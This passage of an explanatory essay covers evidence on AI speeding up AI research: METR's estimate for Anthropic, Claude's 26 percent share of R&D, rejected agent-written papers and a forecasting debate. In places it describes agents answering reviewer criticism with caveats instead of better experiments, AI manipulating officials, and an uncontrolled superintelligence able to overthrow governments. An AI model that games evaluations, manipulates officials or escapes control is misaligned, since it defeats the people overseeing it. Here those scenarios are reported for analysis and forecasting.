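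METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
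| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It may also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. All the figures measure performance on well-specified tasks, where AI companies are best at improving their models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index also contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's.

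Outsiders could not have reached the same conclusion from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that progress in public models could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace even if people do almost all the research. METR's comparison period starts at about the time of that earlier acceleration, so the recent acceleration is measured against a pace that was already faster.

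METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but warned that this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

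Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public still has a carefully measured increase in test scores and an independent group's judgement about its cause.

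Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

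This fits poorly with the theory that AI companies always exaggerate their progress to attract money. But Anthropic also had a reason to keep its figure below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

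### What Anthropic's 26 percent measures

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 kinds of task at its most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises, while AI does most of the work.

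No kind of task reached AL5. More than 90 percent of the work was at least at the level where AI and people collaborate.

If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). To reach Cotra's tenfold gain, they would also have to do everything else 7.4 times as fast. The 26 percent figure could be accurate even if the overall gain were far below tenfold. A large gain could also come mostly from work that people still lead.

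The jump from less than 1 percent may exaggerate how sudden the change was, since a small improvement can move a common task from one level to the next. Claude may also be a poor judge of its own contribution, even with a separate model doing the grading. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators monitor key figures like this one. Until they do, the figure is better evidence of a rapid change in how Anthropic works than of how close the company is to working without researchers.

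### Two papers that reviewers rejected

The most direct evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers comes from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project whose core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan. In its first experiment, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store.

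In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then set AI agents a much harder test. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online.

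Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and separate credits for experiments. It could use the web and delegate work to other agents. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One scored two out of six and the other scored one, both clear rejections.

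The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. Both started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up too soon. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half its budget for models, and both submitted papers over the page limit.

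The agents also had AI reviewers. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later described. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reliable AI reviewers could help train better researchers through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether the reviewer can recognise good work or just rejects everything.

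Two papers are a very small sample. The graders could also have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and had co-written the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues chose them over anonymous reviewers because conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS ran two committees on the same submissions, the results suggested that repeating the process would reject about half the accepted papers. The graders' bias probably doesn't explain the result, since the AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms.

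Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude or the software that ran it. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The paper came out in August, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by the end of September. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions and hand the engineering to Claude, which would speed them up even if Claude couldn't choose a good question itself. According to Globaia, METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of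 it comes from improving a known score, the agents' poor judgement would matter much less.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, published on 27 November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, companies have a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, but AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use them. The loop continues long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months.

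Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it a high probability. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at about 20 percent for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, though in the conversation Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50 percent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He also expects faster research to fix today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need in order to learn.

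Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees an 80 percent chance of no explosion before 2029. If an explosion before 2029 would also bring full automation by 2040, his forecasts imply about a 37 percent chance of full automation by 2040 without one (30 of those 80 percentage points). So he doesn't expect progress to stall if the software loop fails to produce an explosion. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

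Patel had planned a debate but found the two men agreed more than he expected. Both think even Erdil's lower probability is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

### If the loop ran

Even if a company automated its research in 2027 and had superintelligence in its data centres a year later, someone would still have to show that a new medicine worked in people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace of progress, but that describes progress in AI.

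Superintelligence could make clinical trials more productive without making each one much shorter. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and AI could raise this to one in two by choosing better candidates. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many medicines. More effective drugs would also need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that worked twice as well could be tested on about a quarter as many people. But a trial of five-year survival would still take five years, unless doctors accepted an earlier sign that the drug worked, such as a blood test result.

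Construction would be slow at first and might then become very fast. Superintelligence could design a robot in a day, but people would have to build the first factories to make it. If robots could then build more robots and double their number every six months, a thousand would become a million in five years, or in twenty if each doubling took two years. The speed would depend on mines, power stations and machine tools as well as intelligence. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of what might follow if AI progress tripled in speed. The study treated an unprecedented rise in global energy consumption as one sign of extremely rapid growth.

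Legal delays are different because people can remove them whenever they choose. A government that had seen AI cure one disease might approve the next treatment in weeks. It might also become frightened of superintelligence, with good reason, and impose more restrictions. The AI Futures Project's suggestion that AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape assumes that officials would want the AI's advice or that the AI could manipulate them.

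The critics' argument about bottlenecks is strongest for benefits that require people's cooperation or physical work. It is much less reassuring about an AI that nobody controls, because such an AI wouldn't need institutions like hospitals to adopt it first. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argues that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such a system, even if it had trained entirely inside a data centre.
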